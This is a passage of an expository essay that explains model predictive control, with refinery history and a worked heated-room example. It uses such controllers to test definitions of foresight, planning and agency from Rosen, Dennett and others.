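# Model Predictive Control as a Test of Definitions of Foresight

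## How model predictive control works and why it raises a question about foresight

Model predictive control (MPC) is a method of automatic control that engineers developed in the 1970s for oil refineries and power plants. An MPC controller contains a mathematical model of the process it regulates. At regular intervals, about once a minute in a refinery, it uses the model to calculate the results of different sequences of actions and picks the sequence with the best score. It carries out only the first action in that sequence, then repeats the calculation with new measurements. Refineries and chemical plants have used the method in thousands of installations, and some designers have built it into thermostats.

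The method interests people outside engineering because it looks like foresight. In ordinary speech, people show foresight when they predict the likely results of their possible actions and use those predictions to choose what to do now. Several definitions of foresight, planning and agency require little more than that, and a refinery controller seems to do it every minute. This raises the question of whether a machine that chooses by predicting consequences has foresight. If it does, industry has routinely produced machines with foresight for about fifty years. Anyone who rejects that conclusion needs to explain what the machine lacks. Whether the machine has purposes of its own is a separate question and may have a different answer. A controller that has the bedroom warm by seven might predict very well and still serve only the purposes of the people who installed it.

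The words engineers use encourage the comparison. Qin and Badgwell (2003), in *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology*, write of future violations of a plant's limits being "anticipated and prevented". Mozer, Vidmar and Dodier (1996), in *The Neurothermostat*, write that their heating controller "must anticipate heating demands". In this field, each such word refers to a precise calculation that a patient person could do on paper. Whether the words also apply in their everyday sense depends partly on exactly what the controller calculates.

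### What the controller computes

Engineers call the physical process under control the plant, whether it is a distillation column or a bedroom. The plant's state is the set of quantities that, together with whatever acts on the plant next, determine how it will behave. For a very simple room, the air temperature may be enough. For a more realistic room, Ellis and Alanqar (2018), in *Formulation and Application of an Economic Model Predictive Control Scheme for Thermostats*, add a separate temperature for the walls and furniture. Ordinary thermostats don't measure that temperature, so their controller has to estimate it from the air temperature and the record of when the equipment ran.

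The model is a formula that takes a state and an action and returns the state one time step later. Qin and Badgwell found that most industrial controllers use models fitted to test data rather than derived from physics and chemistry. Engineers move a valve by a step, record how temperatures and flows respond over the following minutes or hours, and fit a curve to the response.

A setpoint is the value at which someone wants a measured quantity to stay, such as 20 °C. The cost function is the formula that scores predicted futures, with lower scores being better. A typical industrial cost function squares the predicted gaps between measured quantities and their setpoints, adds them up, and adds a penalty for large or abrupt valve movements. Engineers write this formula, which bears on the question of whose purposes the controller serves. Constraints are limits on the chosen actions or the predicted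 states. The controller cannot break hard constraints, such as how far a valve can open, but it can break soft ones, which adds a large penalty to the score.

With these pieces in place, the loop runs as follows.

1. Sensors report on the plant, and the controller works out the present state, x₀.
2. The controller takes a candidate sequence of actions, u₀, u₁, …, uₙ₋₁, and runs it through the model one step at a time: xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ). The number of steps, n, is the prediction horizon.
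3. The cost function scores the resulting future, for example by J = c(x₁, u₀) + c(x₂, u₁) + … + c(xₙ, uₙ₋₁), and a search routine looks for the sequence with the smallest J that respects the constraints.
4. The controller sends u₀ to the plant and discards u₁ and everything after it.
5. One time step later it goes back to step 1, with the window of prediction moved forward by one step.

Engineers call this practice a receding horizon, because the far end of the window stays the same distance ahead however long the controller runs.

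A model predictive controller discards most of each plan just after computing it because models are imperfect and plants suffer disturbances, such as when someone opens a window or a new batch of crude oil has a different composition. If the controller carried out all twelve steps of a twelve-step plan, by the end it would be acting on a measurement twelve steps old. Measuring and solving again at every step lets it correct its errors as they appear. The discarded steps still matter, because the controller could not have scored the first action without assuming something about what would follow.

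For a small problem, step 3 can be a search through all the possibilities. Industrial controllers usually use methods that need less computation. If the model is linear and the cost function is a sum of squares, the search becomes a quadratic program, which Qin and Badgwell note standard software can solve reliably. Another variant solves the problem in advance for every state and stores the answers, which makes it harder to say when the looking ahead takes place. However the controller gets its answer, the result is a function from measured state to action, which engineers call the control law.

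### A heated room

One heated room is enough to show the method at work. It is 5:00 in the morning, the room is at 10 °C, it is 0 °C outside, and the occupant wants 20 °C at 7:00. Once an hour the controller sets the heater's power, u, anywhere between 0 (off) and 1 (full). The model is

T_next = 0.8T + 8u

With the heater off, the room loses a fifth of its temperature each hour, and an hour at full power adds 8 degrees. The cost function is total energy, which here is the sum of the hourly settings. The constraint is that the room must be at 20 °C at 7:00.

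Suppose the prediction horizon is two hours. Whatever power u₀ the controller sets at 5:00, the model gives a temperature at 6:00 of 8 + 8u₀. Feeding that back into the model with a second setting, u₁, gives a temperature at 7:00 of 6.4 + 6.4u₀ + 8u₁. For this to equal 20, the two settings must satisfy

6.4u₀ + 8u₁ = 13.6

Full power from 6:00 to 7:00 raises the temperature at 7:00 by 8 degrees, while full power from 5:00 to 6:00 raises it by only 6.4, because some of the earlier heat has leaked out by then. The plan that uses the least energy therefore does as much of the heating as possible in the last hour. It sets u₁ = 1, and the earlier hour supplies the remaining 5.6 degrees, which takes 5.6/6.4 = 0.875 of full power. The controller sets the heater to 0.875 at 5:00 and to 1 at 6:00, and the room goes from 10 to 15 to 20 °C. Full power at 5:00 followed by 0.9 at 6:00 would also reach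 20 °C, but it would use 1.9 units of energy instead of 1.875.

With a one-hour horizon, the prediction made at 5:00 stops at 6:00, when no requirement applies, so the cheapest action is to leave the heater off. The room cools to 8 °C. At 6:00 the prediction includes 7:00 for the first time, but even full power gives only 0.8 × 8 + 8 = 14.4 °C. With a hard constraint, the problem would have no solution. With a soft constraint, the controller runs the heater at full power, and the room is still 5.6 degrees too cold when the occupant gets up. The model, the heater and the cost of energy are the same as before, so the difference is due entirely to the shorter horizon. Qin and Badgwell report that engineers generally set the horizon long enough to capture the full effects of the actions under consideration.

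An ordinary on-off thermostat, by contrast, switches the heater on when the temperature falls below the setpoint and off when it rises above, usually with a small gap between the two thresholds to keep it from switching on and off rapidly. Early models used a strip of two metals that bent as the room cooled and closed an electrical circuit. The strip's position depends only on the present temperature. If the setpoint rises to 20 °C at 7:00, the heater stays off until then. By that time the room has cooled to 6.4 °C, and two hours at full power warm it only to 18.5 °C. The occupant can set a timer to raise the setpoint at 5:00. The room is then warm in time (a little too warm, if the thermostat switches only once an hour), but only because the occupant looked ahead.

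| Controller | Power at 5:00 | Power at 6:00 | Room at 6:00 | Room at 7:00 | Energy used by 7:00 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MPC, two-hour horizon | 0.875 | 1 | 15 °C | 20 °C | 1.875 |
| MPC, one-hour horizon | 0 | 1 | 8 °C | 14.4 °C | 1 |
| On-off, setpoint raised at 7:00 | 0 | 0 | 8 °C | 6.4 °C | 0 |
| On-off, setpoint raised at 5:00 | 1 | 1 | 16 °C | 20.8 °C | 2 |

The table doesn't show the effect of new measurements. Suppose the two-hour controller has set the heater to 0.875, and at 6:00 the thermometer reads 15.5 °C instead of the predicted 15 °C because someone has had the oven on. The controller solves again from 15.5 °C and sets the heater to 0.95 instead of the full power it had planned. If an open window had left the room at 14 °C, full power would have warmed it to 19.2 °C, slightly below the target, because a plan that minimizes only energy keeps no heat in reserve.

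Even this simple controller raises the question about foresight. At 5:00 no requirement applies to the room, but the heater comes on because of a temperature computed for 7:00. If the occupant had asked for 14 °C at 7:00, the same calculation would have left the heater off at 5:00 and set it to 0.95 at 6:00. The controller's current action depends on how its prediction compares with a target, which is roughly what people mean when they say that someone looks ahead. Yet the calculation is only a few lines of school arithmetic, and it is hard to say which of them would count as foresight.

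### From refineries to general industrial use

The idea behind model predictive control predates its industrial use. Qin and Badgwell trace a moving-horizon controller to a 1963 paper by Propoi. They also quote a 1967 textbook by Lee and Markus that describes almost exactly the same loop, in which the controller measures the state, computes a control function very rapidly, uses the first portion of it for a short time, and then measures again. Industry's contribution was to run this loop on working plants.

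Refiners had a particular reason to want model predictive control (MPC), because a refinery usually makes the most money right up against its constraints, with a furnace as hot or a column as full as safety and equipment allow. The mathematical theory of optimal control that followed Rudolf Kalman's work in the early 1960s generally did not deal with constraints. A controller that holds a temperature within a narrow band lets the operators move the setpoint closer to the limit without crossing it. Richalet and colleagues, who published the first description of MPC applications in 1976 and a fuller journal paper in 1978, argued that the profit came from moving the setpoint and that reducing fluctuations alone earned little. Their software, IDCOM, predicted each output as a weighted sum of past inputs and steered it along a smooth path toward its setpoint. They applied it to a distillation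 column in a catalytic cracking unit, a power plant's steam generator and a plant making PVC. On the distillation column, they reported a benefit of $150,000 a year from drawing off more of the lighter, more valuable product.

Engineers at Shell Oil had independently developed a similar method, which they first used in 1973. Cutler and Ramaker presented it in 1979 and 1980 as dynamic matrix control. The matrix is a table of numbers that converts a list of future valve movements into predicted changes in the plant's outputs. The controller can then find the best movements by least squares, the method used to fit a line to data. The original version had no constraints. In 1980 Prett and Gillette described how they had added them for a catalytic cracking unit, the part of a refinery that breaks heavy oil into gasoline and other light products.

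In Qin and Badgwell's survey, vendors reported more than 4,600 applications of model predictive control through 1999, over twice the number of about five years earlier. Of the applications that could be classified by industry, 67% were in refining. The count is rough because each vendor decided for itself what an application was. It might be a single controller for an entire chemical plant or an engine controller sold in thousands of copies. The largest controller listed regulated 603 outputs of an olefins plant by adjusting 283 inputs.

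These controllers are one layer of a plant's control system. In the arrangement Qin and Badgwell describe, a plant-wide optimizer sets economic targets about once a day, and a local optimizer refines them every hour. The MPC controller moves the unit toward those targets minute by minute, and simple controllers below it adjust individual valves every second. The refinery's MPC controller therefore gets its targets from the optimizers above it, much as the 20 °C target for the heated room comes from the occupant.

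*APC advances FCC unit performance at Pemex Deer Park refinery* (Abokor and Wicmandy, 2024) describes a recent example from the cracking unit of a Texas refinery that can produce 340,000 barrels of motor fuel a day. ("APC" is advanced process control, the industry's term for MPC and related methods.) The system adjusts more than 25 variables to manage 71 others. It replaced an older Shell controller and a separate optimizer that had required operators to use three interfaces. Abokor works for the refinery and Wicmandy for a company in the Yokogawa group, which sells control systems, so their praise of the results should be treated with some caution. According to the trade magazine PTQ (2024), if the estimated boiling range of one heavy product goes above its upper limit, the system first lowers the temperature of a stream returning to the column, and increases the stream's flow only when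 the temperature can go no lower.

Refineries outside Texas also use MPC. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of the Extended Infinite Horizon Model Predictive Control* (2024) reports that the Brazilian oil company Petrobras runs its own MPC package in many process units of the country's main refineries. Romania's Petromidia refinery has had advanced process control on all its installations since 2020 and uses it for prediction, according to chemXplore's *Rompetrol Rafinare*. MPC is still not the most common form of control. In a survey by the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC, 2018), 62% of respondents rated MPC's current impact as high, compared with 91% for PID control. For future impact, the figures were 85% for MPC and 78% for PID. A PID controller adjusts a valve according to the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change, without running a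 model of the plant.

### Thermostats that run the method

Some thermostats run the full predictive loop, unlike the bimetallic strip that the word "thermostat" suggests, which few people would credit with foresight. An early predictive design, the Neurothermostat of Mozer and colleagues, was part of the Neural Network House, a University of Colorado project in which the researchers fitted a real residence with more than 75 sensors.

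The Neurothermostat sets the furnace to on or off every ten minutes. Its horizon is twelve decisions, or two hours, and the controller evaluates all 2¹² = 4,096 possible sequences. For each one, a thermal model of the house predicts the indoor temperatures. The researchers took the model's constants from the building itself. With hourly steps and 0 °C outside, these constants give about T_next = 0.84T + 7.5u, so the heated room above is close to a real house. The controller carries out the first decision in the cheapest sequence and repeats the process ten minutes later.

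The cost function adds the cost of gas to what Mozer and colleagues call misery, with both measured in dollars. Misery is zero when the house is empty. When someone is home, it grows with the square of the gap between the actual temperature and 22.5 °C, after an allowance of one degree. The researchers converted misery to dollars by valuing lost productive work at 28 dollars an hour, and they tried values from one to three hours for the work a person would lose in a day spent five degrees too cold.

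Since misery depends on whether anyone is home, the controller needs to forecast occupancy as well as temperature. A lookup table captures the household's regular habits, indexed by time of day and whether the house is occupied now. A small neural network predicts what the table misses, using the day of the week, occupancy over the past few hours, and occupancy at the same time on earlier days and in earlier weeks. On the most irregular artificial schedules tested, the two together had 74% of the error of a forecaster that assumed occupancy would not change. The table alone had 94% of that forecaster's error, and the network alone had 91%.

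Mozer and colleagues compared the Neurothermostat with three simpler policies. A constant-temperature policy held the house at 22.5 °C. An occupancy-triggered policy lowered the setpoint to 18 °C whenever the house was empty. A setback thermostat lowered the setpoint to 18 °C half an hour before the resident's average departure time for that day of the week and raised it half an hour before the average return. The mean daily costs, in dollars of gas and misery combined, were as follows.

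| Work lost in a cold day | Neurothermostat | Constant temperature | Occupancy-triggered | Setback thermostat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 hour | 6.77 | 7.85 | 7.49 | 8.12 |
| 3 hours | 7.05 | 7.85 | 8.66 | 9.74 |

The Neurothermostat cost about a tenth less than its best rival in both cases. The setback thermostat also acts early, starting to warm the house before anyone is due back, but it did worst, costing between one and three dollars a day more than the Neurothermostat. It acts early without acting on a prediction, because it follows averages whatever the resident is doing that day, while the Neurothermostat's forecast changes with the latest sensor readings.

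These costs come from simulations. The occupancy data were real, covering eight months of one resident's comings and goings, but the house was simulated with the controller's own thermal model, and the outdoor temperature was fixed at 0 °C. The controller therefore modelled the building perfectly and could be wrong only about occupancy. As comfort is given more weight, the controller's lead over the constant-temperature policy shrinks from 1.08 dollars a day to 0.80, although its lead over the other two policies grows. If discomfort is weighted heavily enough relative to gas, the best plan is to keep the house warm all day, which the constant-temperature policy does without predicting anything.

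Commercial designs followed. *Radiant heating controls and methods for an environmental control system* (Modi, Matsuoka and Malhotra, 2013), a patent granted to the thermostat maker Nest Labs, describes a thermostat that uses MPC for radiant heating. These systems warm and cool slowly, so the room keeps getting hotter after the thermostat cuts the heat. The thermostat fits a model to the home's temperature history, generates a set of on-off heating patterns, predicts the temperature curve each would produce, and picks the best using a cost function that can penalize larger deviations from the setpoint more heavily. One version first checks whether MPC would do better than another control method. The patent shows that Nest Labs developed this design and thought it worth protecting, but not that the thermostats it sold used it.

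Ellis and Alanqar, of the building-controls company Johnson Controls, combine the predictive loop with an ordinary thermostat. Their controller chooses a setpoint within the occupant's comfort range and leaves the thermostat to switch the heating or cooling equipment on and off around it. The controller plans two days ahead in 192 steps of 15 minutes, using forecasts of the weather, electricity prices, and the heat that sunlight, appliances and people will add. This long horizon lets it cool the walls and furniture while electricity is cheap, so that the building needs less cooling during the expensive hours. These published results also come from simulations.

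Most research on the subject has stayed at that stage. In *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) found that only 4% of 2,892 relevant papers on heating and cooling focused on tests in real buildings. Their review also covers reinforcement learning, which learns a control policy from data and may not use a model. They conclude that the industry has not widely adopted either method. *Commercial building HVAC demand flexibility with model predictive control* (2025) gives a slightly more optimistic account, reporting that the industry is beginning to adopt MPC and that a few controls companies include it in their products.

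A single working thermostat of this kind would be enough to test a definition of foresight, so whether the loop works outside a simulation matters more here than sales. The evidence that it does is reasonably good, though the size of the benefit is uncertain. Khabbazi and colleagues reviewed 104 papers on field trials and judged that 71% of the trials had used procedures that could make their savings estimates unreliable. In the remaining trials, costs fell by an average of 16% in homes and 13% in commercial buildings, with longer trials weighted more heavily. Only 13 of the papers included anything about the costs or difficulties of installing and maintaining the systems. Individual buildings can do much better than the average. *Implementation Lessons and Future Pathways for Scalable Model Predictive Control* describes a controller that its developers tested in a large office building from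 2020 to 2025, unusually long for such research, and reports energy savings of 45% when the controller was run for efficiency.

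## Definitions of foresight and planning that the controller appears to meet

Whether the heated-room controller has foresight depends on the definition of foresight. Biologists, philosophers and cognitive scientists have proposed definitions of foresight and of the related concepts of anticipation, planning and agency. Most wanted to explain how living things differ from other matter, or how deliberate choice differs from reflex, and few had industrial controllers in mind. A controller may therefore fit the wording of their definitions even if they didn't mean to include it.

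A definition of foresight may give a sufficient condition, which guarantees foresight, or only a necessary one, which anything with foresight must meet. If the controller meets a condition offered as sufficient, either it has foresight or the definition is wrong. If the condition is offered only as necessary, the controller can meet it and lack foresight without the definition being wrong. Crocodiles, for example, have hearts, which are necessary for being a mammal, but they are not mammals.

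### Acting on a model's predictions

The definition closest to MPC comes from theoretical biology. Robert Rosen's *Anticipatory Systems* (2012, first published in 1985) studies systems that use the predictions of internal models to control their present behavior. Rosen's definition, as quoted in Chrisley's *Some Foundational Issues Concerning Anticipatory Systems*, says that an anticipatory system contains a predictive model of itself, its environment or both, which lets it change state at one instant "in accord with the model's predictions" about a later instant.

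Rosen wanted to distinguish anticipatory systems from reactive ones, whose behavior depends only on the present and the past. An anticipatory system uses a predictive model, and because the prediction exists now, it can cause present behavior without the effect preceding its cause. Rosen notes that science had routinely excluded anticipatory systems because, taken literally, they would respond to the future itself. Louie (2010), in *Robert Rosen's anticipatory systems*, maintains that they do not violate causality and presents Rosen's theory as the conceptual basis for foresight studies.

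Rosen expected the definition to apply widely, since he argued that much or most biological behavior relies on predictive models, from the molecular level upward. His daughter, Judith Rosen, gives examples from western New York in her preface to the second edition. Native plants there begin to go dormant in August, partly in response to changing day length. Potted tropical plants keep blooming until the first freeze kills them, because they come from places without such winters and carry no information about them.

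The heated-room controller fits the definition. It contains a predictive model of its environment, the formula T_next = 0.8T + 8u. At 5:00 it changes state by turning the heater on, in accord with the model's prediction about 7:00. The on-off thermostat has no such formula, so it is reactive. Mihai Nadin, who wrote the introduction to the second edition, quotes a 1986 review in which Minch distinguishes reactive control, which corrects an existing deviation, from anticipatory control, which prevents a predicted one.

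Rosen's definition includes the controller even though engineers wrote its model. He is interested in model-based behavior "irrespective of how the model is generated", and even irrespective of whether the model is any good. The controller with a one-hour horizon therefore also qualifies, although the room is still cold when the occupant gets up.

Chrisley, who comes to the subject from cognitive science, tightens the definition. He requires the prediction to cause the behavior, so it is not enough that an observer could describe the system as if it predicted. He also requires the prediction to be part of the system. In the simplest case he writes

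S(t + 1) = F(S(t), S*(t + 1))

where S is the system's state and S* is its own prediction of that state. The next state depends on the present state and on the prediction. Chrisley then adds inputs, outputs and an environment. If a system's outputs affect its later inputs, it has to predict its own outputs in order to predict its inputs well. The heated-room controller is in this position, because the thermometer reading at 6:00 depends on what the heater does at 5:00, and its model has a term for the heater.

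Chrisley also distinguishes the time when an anticipation occurs from the time it concerns. A person can anticipate December 25 on the 23rd and again on the 24th. The controller likewise predicts the 7:00 temperature at 5:00 and again, from a new reading, at 6:00. In Chrisley's terms the controller is "forgetful", since it makes the second prediction without consulting the first. The predicted temperature is a number inside the program and the heater setting depends on it, so the controller seems to meet his stricter version as well.

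The controller might not meet a version of the definition that FoAM's wiki page *Anticipatory Systems* attributes to Rosen, which requires a "natural system" with a model of itself *and* of its environment. The word "natural" probably doesn't exclude the controller, because Rosen contrasts natural systems with formal ones, such as systems of mathematics, and a heater is not a formal system. The requirement of a self-model is harder to meet. The controller's model represents what the heater does but not how the controller will decide. When the controller plans at 5:00, it treats the 6:00 setting as part of a fixed plan, although it will measure and solve again at 6:00. Whether its model counts as a model of itself depends on where one draws the boundary of the system.

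Nadin goes further and holds that no machine running an algorithm can anticipate, because living things are too complex for any algorithm to capture. He believes Rosen would also have denied that computation could produce anticipation. Nadin may be right about complexity, but Rosen's definition mentions only a model, its predictions and a change of state, so excluding algorithms adds a condition to it. That condition also weakens Rosen's project. Rosen thought that predictive models could explain many of the unique properties of organisms, but they explain much less if they produce anticipation only in things that are already alive.

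Rosen may not have known about predictive controllers. He wrote that such strategies were "curiously absent" from formal approaches to automatic control, but the loop had been in a textbook since 1967 and in industrial use since 1973. His oversight is understandable, since he was a biologist writing in early 1979, when only a few descriptions were in print. *Neurofuzzy Anticipatory Systems*, a 1997 paper that proposes a controller built from neural networks and fuzzy if-then rules, repeats his remark. The oversight is less excusable in a control paper of that date, because vendors had by then reported roughly two thousand applications. According to Nadin, Vámos, a reader with an interest in control theory, could find nothing new in Rosen's book when he reviewed it in 1987 for *Automatica*, the journal that had published the 1978 paper by Richalet and colleagues.

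### Trying out actions before taking them

A plant that goes dormant in August meets Rosen's definition, even though it has only one response to shortening days. Other definitions require a choice among alternatives, which is closer to what people usually mean by foresight.

In books from the mid-1990s, the philosopher Daniel Dennett sorted creatures by how they test their behavior. Darwinian creatures have fixed responses, and natural selection kills those whose responses are bad. Skinnerian creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, try various actions in the world and repeat the ones that bring rewards. Popperian creatures first try actions out in an inner stand-in for the world, and so discard the worst ones without risk. They are named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who remarked that this lets our hypotheses die in our place. Gregorian creatures, named after the psychologist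 Richard Gregory, also think with tools from their culture, such as words.

The Neurothermostat is close to a textbook case of Popperian testing. Half of the 4,096 sequences it runs through its model begin with the furnace setting it then rejects, and the occupants never experience the results. Dennett's contrast with Skinnerian creatures also holds. A Skinnerian thermostat would have to let the occupant wake up cold a few times before it learned to start early, while the heated-room controller starts early on the first cold morning. One could object that Dennett was describing creatures, and that each of his types builds on the ones below it. The heated-room controller has never learned anything by trial and error, so it would lack the Skinnerian level. That makes it an unusual Popperian creature, but it still tests actions in its model before taking them.

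*Plans, Planning, and Intention*, a 2026 conference paper, states a similar idea as its thesis: "Planning is simulation of outcomes from future decisions using a model of the environment." On this definition, such simulation is both necessary and sufficient for planning. The paper argues against the philosopher Michael Bratman. According to the paper, he holds that an agent ends its deliberation by forming an intention and only then begins to plan, and that the intention shifts the agent's reasoning from ends to means.

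The paper counters this with reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which an agent learns the value of actions from their outcomes. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also learns how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. It can then simulate series of actions and calculate what to expect from them. This simulation is itself the deliberation, so the agent doesn't need to form an intention before it plans. Planning can also cover several levels of detail at once, such as whether to get a drink and how to move the arm to pick it up.

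In the heated room, the thesis's future decisions are the heater settings at 5:00 and 6:00, its outcomes are the temperatures and the energy used, and its model is the formula. The controller also behaves in a way that the paper treats as evidence of planning. In experiments where an early choice affects which later options are available, a planner's first choice should change if the later rewards or the links between the stages change. When the occupant asks for 14 °C instead of 20 °C, the controller's setting at 5:00 drops from 0.875 to zero. Better insulation also changes this setting. If the room lost only a tenth of its temperature each hour, the model would be T_next = 0.9T + 8u. The controller would then need 7.2u₀ + 8u₁ = 11.9, and it would set the heater to about 0.54 at 5:00 and to full power at 6:00.

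The heated-room controller may still fall short, because the paper says its thesis implies that means and ends are selected together, and the occupant has fixed this controller's end. The Neurothermostat comes closer, because it trades off gas use against discomfort to determine how warm the house should be. Both would have more difficulty satisfying Bratman's view, as the paper describes it. A controller with a receding horizon recomputes what to do at 6:00 when 6:00 arrives, so it is hard to find anything in it that resembles an intention.

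In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) assumes that agency comes in a range of forms and argues that artificial reinforcement learners meet plausible conditions for a minimal one. He concludes that those that use a model of the environment to search forward are capable of something that "may reasonably be called action for reasons". The Neurothermostat can fairly be described as searching forward. But Butlin's claim covers reinforcement learners, and the heated-room controller learns nothing, so his argument doesn't settle whether it has minimal agency or acts for reasons.

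Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, give three conditions for agency. An agent must be able to create an internal model of the world, work out with it what its possible actions would probably lead to, and reliably carry out the action with the highest expected utility. Expected utility is the value of an action's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

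E = p₁U₁ + p₂U₂ + …

In their example, someone decides whether to walk to campus when the chance of rain is 0.8. The exercise adds 5 utility and getting wet subtracts 10, so walking has a utility of −5 in the rain and 5 otherwise. Its expected utility is 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 5 = −3, and the person should take the bus if its expected utility is higher.

Adlam and colleagues use the word "create" broadly enough to include a controller that received its model from engineers, though the word alone seems to exclude one. Their agent takes in sensory information and forms a representation of its present surroundings and its own position in them. They assume that it already knows how the world will respond to its actions, and they set learning aside. In this sense, the controller creates a world-model when it reads 10 °C from the thermometer and starts its predictions from that value. Its own position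 in the world appears in the model as the 8u that its heater contributes.

The controller meets the other two conditions with little difficulty. When only energy use counts against a plan and nothing is uncertain, the plan's expected utility is minus the energy it uses. The controller finds the plan with the highest utility among those that warm the room in time, and carries out that plan's first step. Adlam and colleagues treat uncertainty as optional, and they assume in their main argument that the agent knows exactly what each action would do.

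Adlam and colleagues use the conditions to examine whether a system that obeys only quantum mechanics, with none of the stable, copyable states of everyday objects, could be an agent. They argue that deliberation requires copying, because the agent needs a fresh copy of its world-model for each action it considers. The Neurothermostat does this when it starts all its predictions from the same temperature reading. A purely quantum system cannot, because the no-cloning theorem rules out perfect copies of an unknown quantum state. For this argument the conditions only have to be necessary, which is how they are presented, so a refinery that meets all three is not a counterexample. However, Adlam and colleagues also refer to "agency as we have defined it", which sounds more like a full definition.

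Adlam and colleagues mention thermostats in passing. They borrow a classification from the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, whose simplest class is reflex agents that follow fixed rules, with the thermostat as the standard example. Adlam and colleagues place their own conception of agency closest to the utility-based class, which they illustrate with a robot taxi that scores routes by time, cost and comfort. They are plainly thinking of an on-off thermostat, but a thermostat that runs MPC belongs in the same class as the taxi.

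### Detaching from the present

Some cognitive scientists hold that a mind, as opposed to a merely adaptive system, has to represent what does not exist, meaning things that are not yet true or that the organism wants to make true. On this view, the purpose of a mind is to coordinate behavior with the future. The controller appears to meet this condition, since it computes a temperature of 20 °C for 7:00 when the room is at 10 °C, and 20 °C is also the target. But the view also requires the organism to produce the representation from within, and not as a consequence of what it currently perceives. All the controller's predictions start from the latest thermometer reading, so a strict reading of this requirement would exclude it. That reading would also exclude a person who sees dark clouds and goes back for an umbrella.

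Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy (2020) make a similar distinction in *From allostatic agents to counterfactual cognisers*. They are responding to the idea that cognition evolved to coordinate behavior with a changing environment. Interpreted broadly, this idea would count even bacteria as cognitive, since they adjust their activity to external signals. Corcoran and colleagues think this blurs important differences in how organisms deal with uncertainty.

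They start from the free energy principle, a mathematical account of how organisms stay alive. An organism survives by keeping to a fairly small set of states typical of its kind. A fish on dry land is far outside its set, so what it senses there is improbable and has high surprise, defined as −log p for an outcome with probability p. Organisms cannot calculate surprise directly. According to the principle, they instead minimize free energy, which is never smaller than surprise and depends only on their internal and sensory states. They can do this by revising their internal model or by acting to change what they sense.

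Biologists distinguish two ways an organism stays within bounds. In homeostasis, as usually described, it corrects departures that have already happened. In allostasis, it acts before they happen, based on predicted needs. The on-off thermostat is a standard example of homeostasis, and MPC looks much like allostasis. Corcoran and colleagues consider neither sufficient for biological cognition, a term they reserve for agents that can "detach from the present and engage in counterfactual (active) inference", which means working out what would follow from situations that are not actual.

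The controller meets the counterfactual part of the definition, because it can compute what would follow from a plan that it rejects, such as starting at full power. The word "detach" is less clear. If it means only that the agent considers times other than now, the controller detaches every time it predicts. It could also mean that the agent stops interacting with its surroundings, as someone does when lying in bed planning a holiday. Corcoran and colleagues may well intend this stronger sense, since they mention cognitive processes that seem entirely cut off from a person's current interactions with the world.

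A controller in normal operation does nothing of that kind, because each prediction begins with the latest measurement and leads to a heater setting. But the program would run just as well from an imaginary starting temperature, and engineers use controllers this way when they test them on simulated plants. The calculation is the same in both cases. The stronger sense also requires the agent to start the calculation itself, without a measurement or an engineer to prompt it. The heated-room controller doesn't do that, although adding a timer and a list of made-up temperatures would bring it close.

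Other philosophers who accept the free energy principle reject this restriction. They argue that allostatic control is enough for cognition and occurs wherever an organism selects actions that keep its expected future free energy low. On their view, plants and microorganisms have cognition, and a criterion that excludes them underrates what organisms without nervous systems can do. A heating controller also acts ahead of predicted departures from its target, so it might seem to meet this criterion even more easily than the restricted one. The most likely obstacle is that the criterion concerns organisms, which regulate the conditions of their own survival, whereas the controller would keep working even if the bedroom it regulates stayed cold.

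### Cheap criteria

Simple, fully understood machines already meet several criteria that may be sufficient for foresight. They meet Rosen's definition, which is sufficient if anticipation in his sense is enough for foresight. They also meet the criterion of Popperian testing and the thesis of *Plans, Planning, and Intention*, which are sufficient if planning is enough for foresight. They meet the criterion of Corcoran and colleagues if "detach" is taken in the weaker sense and the criterion is extended to machines. They meet the three conditions of Adlam and colleagues just as easily, but those conditions are only necessary, so meeting them does not establish foresight.

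The history of arithmetic suggests that a criterion need not be wrong just because a thermostat can meet it. A reasonable criterion for being able to add is giving the correct sum of any two numbers within some range. Pocket calculators meet it, and so did brass machines in the seventeenth century. Someone who believed that only a mind could add would have had good reason, on seeing such a machine, to give up that belief, but not to change the criterion. The same could be true of foresight.

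Showing that an easily met criterion is wrong requires the further premise that the machine lacks foresight. Neither the simplicity of the heated-room controller nor the fact that people can follow its every step does much by itself to establish this premise, though these may be why many people will find it obvious. If neuroscientists explained every step by which a person plans a journey, nobody would conclude that the person had not planned it. Simplicity is a better reason for doubt, but anyone who relies on it has to explain what the simple machine lacks.

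How much it matters that a criterion is easy to meet also depends on what its author wanted from it. Rosen wanted to separate anticipatory systems from reactive ones, and his definition classes the predictive controller as anticipatory and the on-off thermostat as reactive, as an engineer would. The issue matters more for Corcoran and colleagues. They restrict their criterion to biology, so it does not apply to thermostats. Without that restriction, and with the weaker sense of "detach", it would count a predictive thermostat, but not bacteria, as cognitive. Anyone who finds that result absurd has a reason to insist on the stronger sense.

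## Whether using a model is a fact about the controller or only about its description

Rosen's definition requires an anticipatory system to contain a predictive model, and the other criteria that the heated-room controller appears to meet all involve a model or something like one. These criteria presuppose that a device either uses a model or doesn't. Control theory gives a reason to doubt this, because an engineer can often write the same control law either as a calculation that predicts several futures and compares them or as a short formula that depends only on the present measurement. If both describe the device equally well, whether it is said to use a model may depend more on the engineer's choice of notation than on the device itself.

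### When prediction reduces to multiplication

Suppose the heated room now only has to stay at 20 °C while it is 0 °C outside. Half power is enough, since 0.8 × 20 + 8 × 0.5 = 20. Let e be the temperature error, in degrees above 20, and let v be the change in heater power from one half. The model of the room becomes

e_next = 0.8e + 8v

Suppose also that the cost function adds up the squared future errors plus 64v² for each step, and ignore the heater's limits for the moment. With a one-hour horizon, the controller minimizes

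J = (0.8e + 8v)² + 64v²

The derivative of J with respect to v is 12.8e + 256v, which is zero when v = −0.05e. A controller that searches every possible setting for the best predicted result therefore produces the same output as a device that multiplies the error by −0.05. At 18 °C, both raise the power from 0.5 to 0.6.

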